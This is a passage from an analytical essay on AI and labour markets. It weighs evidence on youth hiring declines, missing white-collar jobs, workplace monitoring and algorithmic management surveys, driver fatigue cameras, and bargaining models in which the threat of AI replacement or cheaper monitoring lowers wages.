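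This resembles the version of the invented company in which people stay in their jobs and all 100 posts remain filled. Young French people have fewer permanent jobs to apply for, but there is no sign yet that companies using AI need fewer people overall. However, the first finding comes from comparing occupations and the second from comparing companies. A company could have as many employees as its competitors but a smaller share of young ones.

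Canadian evidence gives less support to the AI explanation. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for 15- to 29-year-olds than for people aged 30 to 49. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that growth was also weaker for people without a degree, which is hard to attribute to a technology that mainly affects graduates' work.

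Employers in Canada have hired less since ChatGPT's release, regardless of exposure to AI, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. A further Statistics Canada study in November 2026 found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

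AI can't easily explain the fall in less exposed jobs. If AI closed off office jobs, rejected applicants might turn to shops and restaurants and make it harder for others to get work there, but those businesses would still hire as many people as before. If they hired fewer, something else must have changed. Mehdi and Frenette mention the adjustment after the pandemic, rapid demographic shifts and trade tensions with the US.

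AI could still have made a bad situation worse in exposed occupations. If youth hiring fell by 17% in jobs with little exposure and 20% in highly exposed ones, a study could reasonably report little evidence of an AI effect and miss a real effect of three percentage points. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while the rates at which people lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal between the two groups. The Bank measures the change from 2019, though, so some of the difference may predate generative AI.

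Whatever the cause, young Canadians who can't find work are in much the same position that workers fear. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and little to job losses. In the US, by contrast, young people's employment in occupations less exposed to AI grew by about 10% in the ADP data, so a generally weak youth job market is a poorer explanation there than in Canada.

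### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The US has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. This is the largest published figure for narrowed opportunities. The earlier trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs by now, and the actual number is about 31.9 million. The researchers' interpretation, quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

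The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual white-collar employment and the researchers' projection, not a count of jobs that AI took over. It therefore depends on how they made the projection. The whole gap would disappear if they had assumed that annual growth in white-collar employment would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower after 2019 than before. An ageing population or lower immigration could reduce growth by that much without any change in technology.

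White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This is firmer evidence that something is wrong, because it compares two measured figures. But the 700,000 accounts for less than half of the 1.5 million shortfall. The rest depends on where the trend line stood in April 2023 and how far it has risen since.

Even with a correct trend line, the missing-jobs estimate would measure the combined effect of everything that changed after 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. The estimate also has no comparison group, whereas the ADP study compares exposed young workers with less exposed ones. Someone who would have become an office administrator may have become a nurse, so a missing job does not necessarily mean an unemployed person.

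The same report gives a smaller figure for industries that use AI widely. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of their job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of postings in those industries, they would now make up between 18.4% and 19.4%. The average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when employers short of staff may have been unusually willing to take beginners, so the decline may partly be a return to normal. But the figure does cover junior jobs specifically, unlike the estimates by Hartley and colleagues, who found a clear fall in postings with one AI exposure score and none with another.

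### Promotions and training

There is less evidence about workers later in their careers. CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 white-collar workers is stuck in a mid-career stall* reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and New York University that tracked 1.3 million mid-career professionals over 25 years. It found that 24.2% had stalled, meaning they went at least five years without a promotion or a meaningful raise. Most of those 25 years came before generative AI, so many careers stalled without it. The figure could serve as a baseline. If AI is removing opportunities for advancement, the share of workers who stall should now rise faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others.

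Fewer junior jobs today may also mean fewer experienced workers later. Junior lawyers develop the judgement for harder work by checking documents, and junior programmers by fixing small bugs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Drawing on theoretical work by Ide and by Garicano and Rayo, they suggest that AI may be automating the routine tasks that used to justify hiring juniors, while making experienced staff more productive.

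In a hypothetical example, a company pays a beginner $60,000, gets routine work worth $55,000 and gives up $10,000 of a senior colleague's time for teaching. It loses $15,000 in the first year and expects to earn it back as the beginner improves. If software can then do the same routine work for $5,000, the beginner's work is worth only $5,000 to the company, and the first-year loss rises to $65,000. The company might still profit eventually, but only if the employee stays, and a competitor that trains nobody can offer a higher salary. Each company would then prefer that others do the training, even if all of them will need experienced people in ten years.

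Several things could prevent this. If experienced workers become scarce, their pay will rise and companies will have more reason to train their own. Beginners might learn faster with AI as a tutor, or learn by checking its work. Employers would have to teach them how, and in the JFF survey only 36% of workers said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI, down from 45% a year earlier. AI may also improve enough to do experienced workers' jobs. Employers would then not need the people they failed to train, but those people would be no better off.

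So far, researchers have measured only the first step, the fall in junior hiring. The evidence that the type of knowledge matters is suggestive at best. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the share of graduates. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and that difference remained significant after the same adjustment. Neither result shows whether people who missed out on a junior job have ended up less skilled.

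Nobody could have observed a shortage of experienced staff yet, because someone who would have started work at 22 in 2023 is only about 25 now. Researchers could follow people who finished their education between 2023 and 2026 and compare their pay and seniority at 30 with that of people who started a few years earlier. If the training argument is right, the later group should be further behind the earlier one in occupations exposed to AI than in others, even among people who eventually found work in their field.

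## Surveillance and management by software

Workers who keep their jobs may have software that times their tasks, assigns the next one and rates their work. They often can't tell what the software records, whether it contains AI or what their manager does with the results, which makes many figures on workplace surveillance hard to interpret.

### Fifteen uses, most of which don't need AI

Electronic monitoring and algorithmic management (software that does part of a manager's job) can both work without AI. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, defines AI separately, as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A time clock monitors workers but is not AI under this definition, because it makes no inferences.

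The OECD groups the tools into 15 uses and counts a firm as an adopter if it has any one of them:

| Type of tool | Uses |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | Allocating schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients, giving task instructions |
| Monitoring | Completion of work, working time, speed, content or tone of conversations, location, fatigue or alertness, health and safety |
| Evaluation | Setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance, keeping a leaderboard |

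Most of these monitoring and management tasks need only ordinary software. A database can record hours and rank staff by output. Software that rates the tone of a phone call or recognises a tired face usually needs AI, because nobody can write a simple rule for what irritation sounds like.

The EU's AI Act applies to only some of these tools, so a worker who gets a warning based on a simple formula may have to rely on data protection or employment law instead.

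### From a scanner to a warning

A hypothetical warehouse worker picks items from shelves with a handheld scanner, which records what she picked, where and when. In one shift she picks 630 items in seven hours, or 90 an hour. Software compares this with a target of 100 an hour and scores her at 90%. The software flags any worker who averages below 95% for two weeks, and a supervisor decides whether to send them a warning.

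A spreadsheet could calculate a warehouse worker's rate from her scanner records, but the result can still be unfair. If a conveyor belt broke down for 40 minutes, the scanner would record only a gap between items. Without those minutes, her rate would be 99.5 items an hour, and she would have nothing to explain. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, reports that warehouses judge workers mainly by productivity metrics set in advance.

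AI can be used at any of these steps. In online customer service centres, AI programs monitor calls, screen activity and keystrokes to assess performance, according to *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025). A supervisor has time to listen to only some of an agent's calls, but AI can rate all of them. In the warehouse, AI could set the target by predicting how long each item should take, or it could draft the warning. The worker would then find it harder to object, because she can't check a model's judgement the way she can check a simple division.

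The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that most current management software assists managers instead of fully automating their decisions, although it often makes work more intense anyway. Online platforms that give out jobs such as programming or teaching leave more of the decisions to software. *Algorithmic control* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, describes platforms that track workers' time, rate them and deactivate their accounts if their performance falls too low.

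### What workers believe

In the GMB union's June 2026 poll, 48% of workers said bosses were using AI to track them or their colleagues. The share who thought they were being tracked themselves may be lower.

The poll also gives reason to doubt that all of this tracking involves AI. Only 29% said that their employer had introduced AI. If the union asked everyone both questions, at least 19% of workers reported AI tracking but not that their employer had introduced AI. Some may have taken "introduced AI" to mean tools like chatbots that staff use themselves. Others were probably describing ordinary monitoring software, which can look the same to the person it monitors.

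In *Algorithmic management*, a survey by the European service union federation UNI Europa and a German political foundation, 34% of about 1,400 workers didn't know whether their workplace used such tools. Most respondents worked in telecoms and information technology, where we would expect people to know more than average about software. A union survey might attract people who feel watched, but there is less reason to expect it to attract people who don't know whether their workplace uses these tools.

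*Digital Surveillance and Algorithmic Management in the Metal Industry* (Öngel, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 665 Turkish metalworkers, conducted for their union. A third of them didn't know whether they had a performance score, 24% said they had one, and 43% said they didn't. The true share with a score could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 57%, even if everyone who gave a definite answer was right. Of the 158 workers who said they had a score, 101 said it at least partly affected their pay, their bonus or whether they kept their job.

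### How common the tools are

The highest figures come from managers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 of them in six countries:

| Firms that use software for | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruction | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

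European firms are about half as likely to use software to evaluate workers as to monitor them. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used such software to reward good performance and 14% to penalize poor performance. The 79% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many Europeans could lose pay because of a score.

The American figures look suspiciously uniform. More than three quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, and very few reported fewer than eight. Many firms must have a time clock and a scheduling program but no leaderboard or fatigue detector, yet such firms hardly appear in the data. American firms may use far more of these tools than European ones, but some managers may also have said yes to everything on the list.

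American workers report less monitoring. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) reports a July 2024 survey of 1,273 workers for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation. In the survey, 68% reported some electronic monitoring. About 45% reported cameras, 37% productivity tracking and 27% location tracking, and 40% said that an automated system assigned their schedules or tasks. Monitoring was much more common in organisations with at least 1,000 workers (88%) than in those with fewer than ten (43%).

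*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of workers, conducted in Europe in late 2024 and early 2025. The polling firm Ipsos reached 70,316 people for telephone interviews through a random sample of mobile numbers. The most common forms of monitoring were mild: 37% of workers reported that their employer digitally tracked their hours, and 36% their entry and exit. Only 14% reported cameras, 12% monitoring of calls or emails, and 11% monitoring of keystrokes, screens or documents. Software automatically ranked 12% of workers against their colleagues, and 7% could automatically lose shifts if their rating fell too low.

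Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) found that a computer program monitored the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocated tasks to 18% and determined the working hours of 10%. This evidence is also strong because it comes from a probability-based survey with more than 36,600 face-to-face interviews across 35 countries (Eurofound, *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)*, 2026). Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that 24% of workers had their hours allocated automatically, more than twice Eurofound's figure. Both surveys are too large for chance to explain the difference, but the wording of the questions may explain it. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked about rosters that workers receive "via a digital device". A worker whose manager writes the roster by hand and sends it through an app might say yes to that, but would be less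 likely to say that a program determines their hours.

These surveys of European employees date from 2024 and early 2025, so they may understate how much employers use AI to monitor staff now. A more recent European figure is much higher, but it covers workers on online platforms, not employees. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority found that 78% of these platform workers faced time tracking, 67% monitoring of their communications and 53% monitoring of their screens. *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), from the managers' association CEC European Managers, reported similar figures as evidence that observation had become routine for "many employees", although the almost 4,000 respondents were platform workers, who are a minority of Europeans.

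### Why managers and workers give different answers

Managers in the OECD survey reported whether their firm used the software at all, so their figures can be much higher than those from workers, who reported only whether it was used on them. For example, if a furniture company with 500 employees tracks its 30 van drivers by GPS and ranks them on a leaderboard, the OECD would count it as using software for both monitoring and evaluation. If all 500 employees answered a survey correctly, only 6% would report that software tracks or ranks them.

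The definition widens the gap further, because a firm counts as an adopter if it has any one of 15 uses. A study for the European Commission, reported by Euronews (2025), used a narrower measure and found that a quarter of workplaces automate decisions that managers traditionally make.

Workers may also not know that they are being monitored. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that employers had explicitly told only about half of monitored workers about it. But almost two thirds of managers told the OECD that their firm consulted workers or their representatives about the tools. Both can be true if a company consults a works council and nobody passes the information on.

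Even workers who know about a tool may not think of it as monitoring. Öngel found that people in the same factory, and even in the same job, disagreed about whether turnstiles and machine screens monitored them. When workers in the survey chose from a list which systems monitored them, 95 chose performance scoring, but 158 later said they had a performance score, so at least 63 workers had a score and didn't count it as monitoring.

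Workers can also overreport monitoring, as the GMB poll suggests, since they may think a camera is on when it isn't. I would trust managers more on the share of firms that own a tool, but the large European surveys of workers are a better guide to how many people have to work under it. Those surveys probably still miss some hidden monitoring.

### Stress, pace and injuries

Monitoring slightly increases stress on average and doesn't seem to improve performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined the results of 70 independent samples. They found these correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1:

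| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
| --- | --- |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting company resources | 0.09 |

If a company monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored workers were in the more stressed half of the company, compared with 46% of the others. The difference is small, but across millions of workers it would affect many people.

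The performance result is the most awkward for employers, since better performance is a main reason for monitoring. Siegel and colleagues had predicted a positive effect, partly because an earlier meta-analysis had found one. However, an average near zero could combine some monitoring that improves performance with some that worsens it. *The Invisible Eye?*, a paper in *Personnel Psychology*, found that call quality was better when less time passed between an employee's assessments. That supports frequent over infrequent assessment, but it doesn't show that monitoring is better than no monitoring. Employees may also have learned to do well on whatever the assessments measured.

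The averages may understate the harm in real workplaces because some of the research comes from laboratories. In one experiment, students with no job at stake put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues concluded that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects found in the field, and that performance targets and feedback may worsen the effects on stress and satisfaction. Their paper also predates the AI that can now assess every call.

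Surveys of workers show larger differences, especially in the pace of work. Hertel-Fernandez compared people according to how often their employer electronically monitored their productivity:

| Workers who reported | Never monitored | Monitored all the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working faster than is healthy or safe | 15% | 46% |
| Feeling anxious at work all or some of the time | 41% | 53% |
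| An injury at work in the past year | about 4% | about 9% |

The gap in pace is too large to be due to chance. The injury figures are much less certain, because only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people, had an injury. After adjusting for the characteristics of workers and workplaces, Hertel-Fernandez still found injuries among 9.6% of constantly monitored workers, compared with 5.2% of those whose productivity was never monitored.

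Statistical adjustment can't rule out that employers monitor dangerous work more closely. A warehouse where people lift heavy boxes against the clock would have more injuries than an office even without scanners, and managers at two warehouses in the same industry can differ a lot in how hard they push staff. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, a study of logistics workers, has the same weakness because its data come from only one point in time. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* found a weak but consistent link with poor health among European workers in general, even after accounting for well-known sources of work stress. The link with accidents varied between countries.

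Researchers could separate the effect of monitoring from that of the job by comparing injury records before and after scanners are introduced in warehouses that adopt them at different times. If injuries rose soon after each introduction but stayed level in warehouses that didn't have scanners yet, dangerous work alone couldn't explain the rise.

### Which tools do the harm

Among the Turkish metalworkers, what the monitoring tools did mattered more than how many there were. Öngel combined workers' answers about pressure, safety and loss of skill into a score from 1 to 5. The score was almost the same for workers who reported one monitoring system (2.39) as for those who reported four or more (2.55). But workers who received timed work orders on a tablet or screen scored 2.72, compared with 2.43 for everyone else. Scores were similarly higher among workers monitored by camera, while turnstiles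 made no difference.

Öngel attributes the pressure to tools that target individual workers, such as tablets that assign each person's next task, rather than tools that treat everyone alike, such as turnstiles. This is plausible, but performance scores are also highly individual, and workers who reported being scored did not feel significantly more pressure than those who did not (2.58 compared with 2.46). Only 95 people reported being scored on that question, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. The comparison group also included some scored workers, which would make the gap look smaller.

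The larger European studies connect different tools with different harms. Eurofound found that performance monitoring had the most consistent association with poor health and wellbeing, and that it slightly worsened exhaustion among people whose jobs were already a strain. Automated task allocation didn't affect that strain. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that autonomy, meaning workers' say over their methods and pace, had the strongest negative links with software that directs how and how fast people work. A worker could therefore feel watched without losing control over her methods, or the reverse.

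Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found that the links between these tools and poor working conditions were almost entirely confined to central and eastern EU countries. They credit labour market institutions in western Europe with preventing the harm. If they are right, rules and worker representation can make the same software less harmful. But employers in the east also use more intrusive monitoring. About half of workers in Romania and Bulgaria reported cameras, compared with 5% in Germany. Some of the difference in harm may come from the tools and the kinds of jobs they monitor.

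Hertel-Fernandez also found that workers' reports of working too fast varied with what they thought monitoring was for. Among workers who strongly agreed that their organisation used monitoring for discipline, 57% said they worked too fast, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. There was no such link where workers thought that monitoring served their safety or helped them improve. But workers judged the purpose themselves, and someone exhausted by an impossible target is likely to suspect the employer's motives, which could explain part of the link.

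### The case for monitoring

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use these tools said the software had improved their decisions, because they had more information, more freedom to decide and could decide faster. Workers can benefit too. A supervisor who relies on memory may favour friends or forget the quiet employee who did the most work, and a complete record makes both less likely. The warehouse worker in the earlier example could use the scanner's data to prove when the belt stopped.

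However, managers were rating their own decisions, and few people think a tool they chose has made their judgement worse. American managers commonly thought the software reduced bias, but managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to think it had no effect or increased bias. Nearly two thirds of the managers who used the tools reported at least one problem. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), followed by an inability to follow the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health (27% each).

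Some evidence from workers supports the managers. In *The power of precision*, Deng, Lu and colleagues surveyed workers in several waves and found that algorithmic monitoring and performance management could make an organisation seem fairer, which supported wellbeing. The benefit was greater when the system was transparent.

Öngel's results seem to contradict this. Metalworkers who strongly agreed that they knew how the system made its decisions had a pressure score of 3.23, compared with 2.04 for those who strongly disagreed. The simplest explanation is that people under the most pressure have the most reason to find out how the system works. Explanations may also reassure workers when the system is fair and alarm them when it isn't. Either way, an employer can't assume that explaining a score will make people happy with it. The better argument for transparency is that workers who don't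 know the rule can't show that the software applied it wrongly.

### Fatigue detection for lorry drivers

Cameras that watch a driver's eyes for signs of sleep are one of the most intrusive forms of monitoring, but they also have the best reason behind them. A driver who falls asleep can kill other people as well as themselves. Drowsy people are poor judges of their own state, and no supervisor is in the cab to notice. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that 60% of lorry drivers already had tracking in their vehicle, compared with less than 10% of all workers.

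Whether fatigue detection is justified depends heavily on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a driver becomes dangerously drowsy in 10 of every 1,000 shifts. The camera detects nine of these, but it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 990 shifts, or about 50. In about 85% of the roughly 59 shifts with an alarm, the alarm would be false.

If the alarm only makes a noise in the cab, this error rate may be acceptable. About 50 drivers get an annoying beep, and nine get a warning that might save a life. But if each alarm goes on the driver's record and three lead to a disciplinary hearing, most of the drivers punished will have been awake. Recording the alarms may also make the road more dangerous, because drivers who fear the record have a reason to cover the lens or hide a bad night's sleep.

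Metalworkers' experience shows why drivers might distrust an employer's promise that the camera is only for safety. In Öngel's survey, 21% agreed that employers used safety as a pretext for monitoring how much people worked. A third said that pressure to work fast sometimes made them break safety rules, and 54% disagreed that digital monitoring prevented accidents. The respondents were factory workers in a union's workplaces, so the percentages may not apply to haulage. But drivers face the same conflict between speed and safety if they have to choose between resting and arriving on time.

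Monitoring drivers with cameras also doesn't fix a bad schedule. Physical monitoring, which includes vehicle tracking, is more common among people who work nights and long hours, according to Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues. If alarms on one route cluster at four in the morning, the company could move the departure time or add a rest stop without knowing any driver's name. If it sends the drivers on a training course instead, it will be treating a scheduling problem as a lack of skill.

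I think there is a strong case for an alarm in the cab if the detector works about as well as in this example. The case for sending named alerts to a manager is weaker, though a company could reasonably want to stop someone who sets off the alarm five times in an hour. A haulage firm could test both by randomly dividing its lorries into three groups: one without cameras, one with an alarm only the driver hears, and one with an alarm that also alerts a manager. If the second and third groups had equally few crashes and near misses, the firm would have no safety reason to collect the names.

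## AI as bargaining power for employers

AI may lower workers' pay even at companies that dismiss nobody. The argument has three premises:

1. AI makes it cheaper for an employer to replace its workers or to monitor them.
2. Workers believe this.
3. They therefore accept lower pay or worse conditions.

If all three are true, AI can hurt workers it never replaces, and a study that counts layoffs or job openings won't detect the harm. But any of the three could be false. The employer may have no usable alternative to its staff, workers may not feel threatened, or they may respond by joining a union instead of accepting less.

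### How an alternative lowers the wage

In a standard economic model of pay negotiations, each side gets at least its fallback, meaning what it would have without an agreement. The two sides then divide the rest of the output:

wage = worker's fallback + worker's share × (output − worker's fallback − employer's fallback)

Suppose a worker's output is worth 100, she could get 40 elsewhere, and her employer would get nothing without her. That leaves 60 to divide, and with an equal split her wage is 40 + 30 = 70. If the employer could earn 20 without her by using AI, only 40 is left to divide. Her wage falls to 40 + 20 = 60, even though AI hasn't done any of her work.

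| Situation | Output | Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | Wage | Employer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| The employer could use AI instead | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| AI also makes the worker more productive | 120 | 40 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Other employers also hire less | 120 | 30 | 20 | 65 | 55 |

When AI also raises her output to 120, her wage returns to 70. A survey of wages would show no loss, but the employer keeps all the extra output, and her share of the total falls from 70% to 58%. In the last row, she earns less because she has fewer jobs to move into, even though she never applies for one.

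The employer's fallback is what it would earn from AI after paying for the software and correcting its mistakes. With output at 100, the worker's wage falls from 70 to 40 as the fallback rises from 0 to 60. Above 60, the employer would replace her because no wage would satisfy both sides. AI that isn't yet good enough to replace her could therefore reduce her pay by up to 43%.

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built the threat of automation into a model of the whole economy. In the model, this threat grows in a boom, when low unemployment would otherwise let workers push up wages. An earlier version of the paper, *Robots or Workers?*, uses this to explain why American wages grew slowly after the Great Recession despite low unemployment. In the model, the option to automate also makes vacancies more valuable to companies, so they create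 more jobs. The model fits the slow wage growth, but other things could have held wages down.

In another theoretical paper, *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), automation weakens workers' bargaining power only if it causes enough unemployment, while faster productivity growth generally strengthens it.

HR Dive reports that, in various studies, more than half of workers didn't negotiate their salary, so the formula describes them less well. But an employer that could manage without a position can still offer less and risk leaving it unfilled.

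### Why better monitoring can lower pay

Monitoring could lower pay without any threat of replacement. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz (1984) considered an employer that can't always see how hard people work and fires anyone it catches slacking. A worker would lose nothing by being fired if the job were no better than her alternatives, so the employer pays extra to make the job worth keeping. The more reliably it catches slackers, the less extra it has to pay.

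The lowest wage at which a worker prefers to work hard is

$w = u + e + \dfrac{e\,(r+b)}{q}$

Here $u$ is the monthly value of being unemployed, and $e$ is what the effort costs her, in money. $r$ is the rate at which she discounts the future, $b$ is the monthly rate at which jobs end for reasons other than slacking, and $q$ is the monthly rate at which the employer catches slackers. The last term is the extra pay.

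In an invented example, $u$ is \$2,500, $e$ is \$500, $r$ is 1% and $b$ is 3%. If the employer catches slackers at a rate of 5% a month, it has to pay \$400 extra, which makes the wage \$3,400. If software raises the rate to 20%, the extra falls to \$100 and the wage to \$3,100, so the worker earns \$300 less for the same effort. In this model, cheaper labour also leads employers to hire more people, which makes unemployment less of a threat and restores part of the lost pay.

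Fear of AI can have the opposite effect. Workers in the survey by Hartley and colleagues put their risk of losing their job to AI at 20% over two years, or about 0.9% a month. Adding that to $b$ raises the extra pay from \$400 to \$490 under the old monitoring, because someone who expects to lose her job however hard she works has less reason to protect it. If AI also makes another job harder to find, $u$ falls and the employer can pay less, so the overall effect depends on which change is larger.

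Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring doesn't improve performance on average, which is consistent with the model, in which people work equally hard before and after monitoring begins. A proper test of the model would compare pay before and after employers install monitoring software. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment that found the effect named in its title, but people might accept less from a software manager for reasons unrelated to their chance of getting caught slacking off.

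The model also applies only where effort is hard to see. An employer that already pays by the piece doesn't need to pay extra to prevent slacking, and one that starts to measure output accurately may pay its best workers more.

### Whether employers have an alternative and workers believe it

Of the two parts of the first premise, cheaper monitoring is easier to accept because many employers already use it. Replacement is harder to establish, since few of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had found AI a good enough substitute to cut jobs. But the threat of replacement requires only that AI have some value to the employer as an alternative. That value differs by occupation, and is probably high for captioning and low for hospital dispatch.

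Companies seem to have used earlier technology to control wages. MIT describes a study co-authored by one of its economists, which found that American firms since 1980 have often automated the jobs of people who earned more than comparable workers. Fortune (2026) reports a similar pattern in manufacturing, where companies find robots more attractive as low-wage labour gets more expensive. Workers who win high pay may therefore be more likely to be replaced. In the example with an output of 100 and an employer's fallback of 20, the employer would rather use AI than pay more than 80.

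The second premise is true of some workers but not of many others. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, about half of the people who didn't use AI at work saw little or no risk to their job. But the survey question doesn't quite match the premise. A worker may feel her job is safe because she expects her employer to keep her at lower pay. Her answer would count as low fear even though the threat had worked.

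Workers' beliefs can also change without any change in the technology. Hiring Lab and several partners, including the central banks of Japan and South Korea, told some full-time workers that experts expected generative AI to replace 14% of jobs, and told others 47%. Both Japanese and American workers moved their forecasts towards the figure they had seen. The effect was small for the year ahead (about 0.03 points in Japan for each point of difference) and larger for forecasts five or ten years away. An employer might therefore gain some bargaining power just by talking about AI, even without working software.

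### Evidence that the threat lowers pay

Evidence for the third premise is thin, and the most direct studies concern earlier kinds of automation. In the unpublished paper *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) found that American workers earned less if their jobs were easier to automate, even where employers hadn't automated them. Their pay also rose less with experience. But jobs that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, which would lower wages in the same way.

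Arnoud found a larger effect where unions were stronger, which follows from the formula. If a strong union wins 80% of the surplus, the wage before AI is 88, and it drops by 16 to 72 when the employer's fallback rises to 20. Workers who get only 20% of the surplus start at 52 and lose 4, which leaves them at 48. The union members lose more because they had won a larger share of the surplus, but they still earn far more than the others.

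In Germany, by contrast, *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) found that the average effect of robots on employers' power over workers was close to zero. The paper estimated that workers in an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each additional euro they produce, then tested whether employers kept more of that euro in districts more exposed to car-industry robots. To separate the effect of the technology from changes in German demand, it predicted robot use from the number of robots in six other European countries. Employers' power did increase over workers in routine jobs in East German districts with low union coverage. The estimates for such workers in high-coverage districts were about ten times smaller and not significant.

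That result could be due to chance, because it comes from splitting workers into 12 groups by region, union coverage and type of work. If robots had no effect in any group, 12 independent tests would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level. The result did hold up under several changes of method. Both papers could also be right. American unions may mainly win higher pay, which gives employers more to take back, while German workers' representatives can also restrict how employers use the technology.

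The closest evidence on AI comes from economists at Apollo Global Management, an investment company. They compared 11 occupations in which people use AI heavily, including programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts, with less exposed ones. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in the exposed occupations, with no significant effect on employment, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). The economists estimate that the 5.8 million workers affected lose \$28 billion a year, or about \$4,800 each. Wage growth slowed most for the lowest paid.

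If AI strengthened employers' bargaining position, we would expect lower pay without job losses. But demand for programmers weakened after the pandemic hiring boom, which would also slow their raises. Axios also points out that building data centres has pushed up pay for electricians and builders, who are in the comparison group. Axios suggests that executives' talk about replacing people scares workers out of asking for more pay. That is plausible, but wage data can't show what workers asked for.

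*Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* estimated that workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive had a 14% chance of saying they were more likely to ask for a raise because of AI. Workers who were neutral about AI's effect on their productivity had an estimated 3.1% chance, and they were also the most afraid of losing their job. Bracha and colleagues suggest that fearful workers think they have little negotiating power.

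Productivity, rather than fear, could explain this difference, since people who get more done have a better case for a raise. Workers who strongly disagreed that AI had helped them felt about as safe as the most productive group, but they were also unlikely to ask for a raise. The result also counts only people whom AI has made more likely to ask, so these data can't distinguish someone too frightened to ask from someone AI hasn't affected.

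Employers may also pay less for work done with AI because they think the work deserves less. In *The AI Penalty*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) ran 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently gave lower pay to workers who had used AI, including in real payments to gig workers. Participants thought AI users had put in less effort and had less of a role in producing the work. The penalty was smaller when an employment contract made a pay cut harder to justify.

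Hartley and colleagues write that companies increasingly consider employees' use of AI in annual performance reviews. A worker could lose a raise for not using AI, but get less credit for her work if she does use it. Their source for the claim about reviews is a news report, however, and it doesn't show how the reviews have affected anyone's pay.

Researchers could test the third premise by giving workers different forecasts, as Indeed Hiring Lab did, and then asking for the lowest pay they would accept to stay in their job next year. If workers who saw the 47% forecast accepted less than those who saw 14%, the threat would have lowered their demands. Real job offers would be a better test, because people may ask for more in a survey than they would when negotiating with their boss.

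### Workers who train the software

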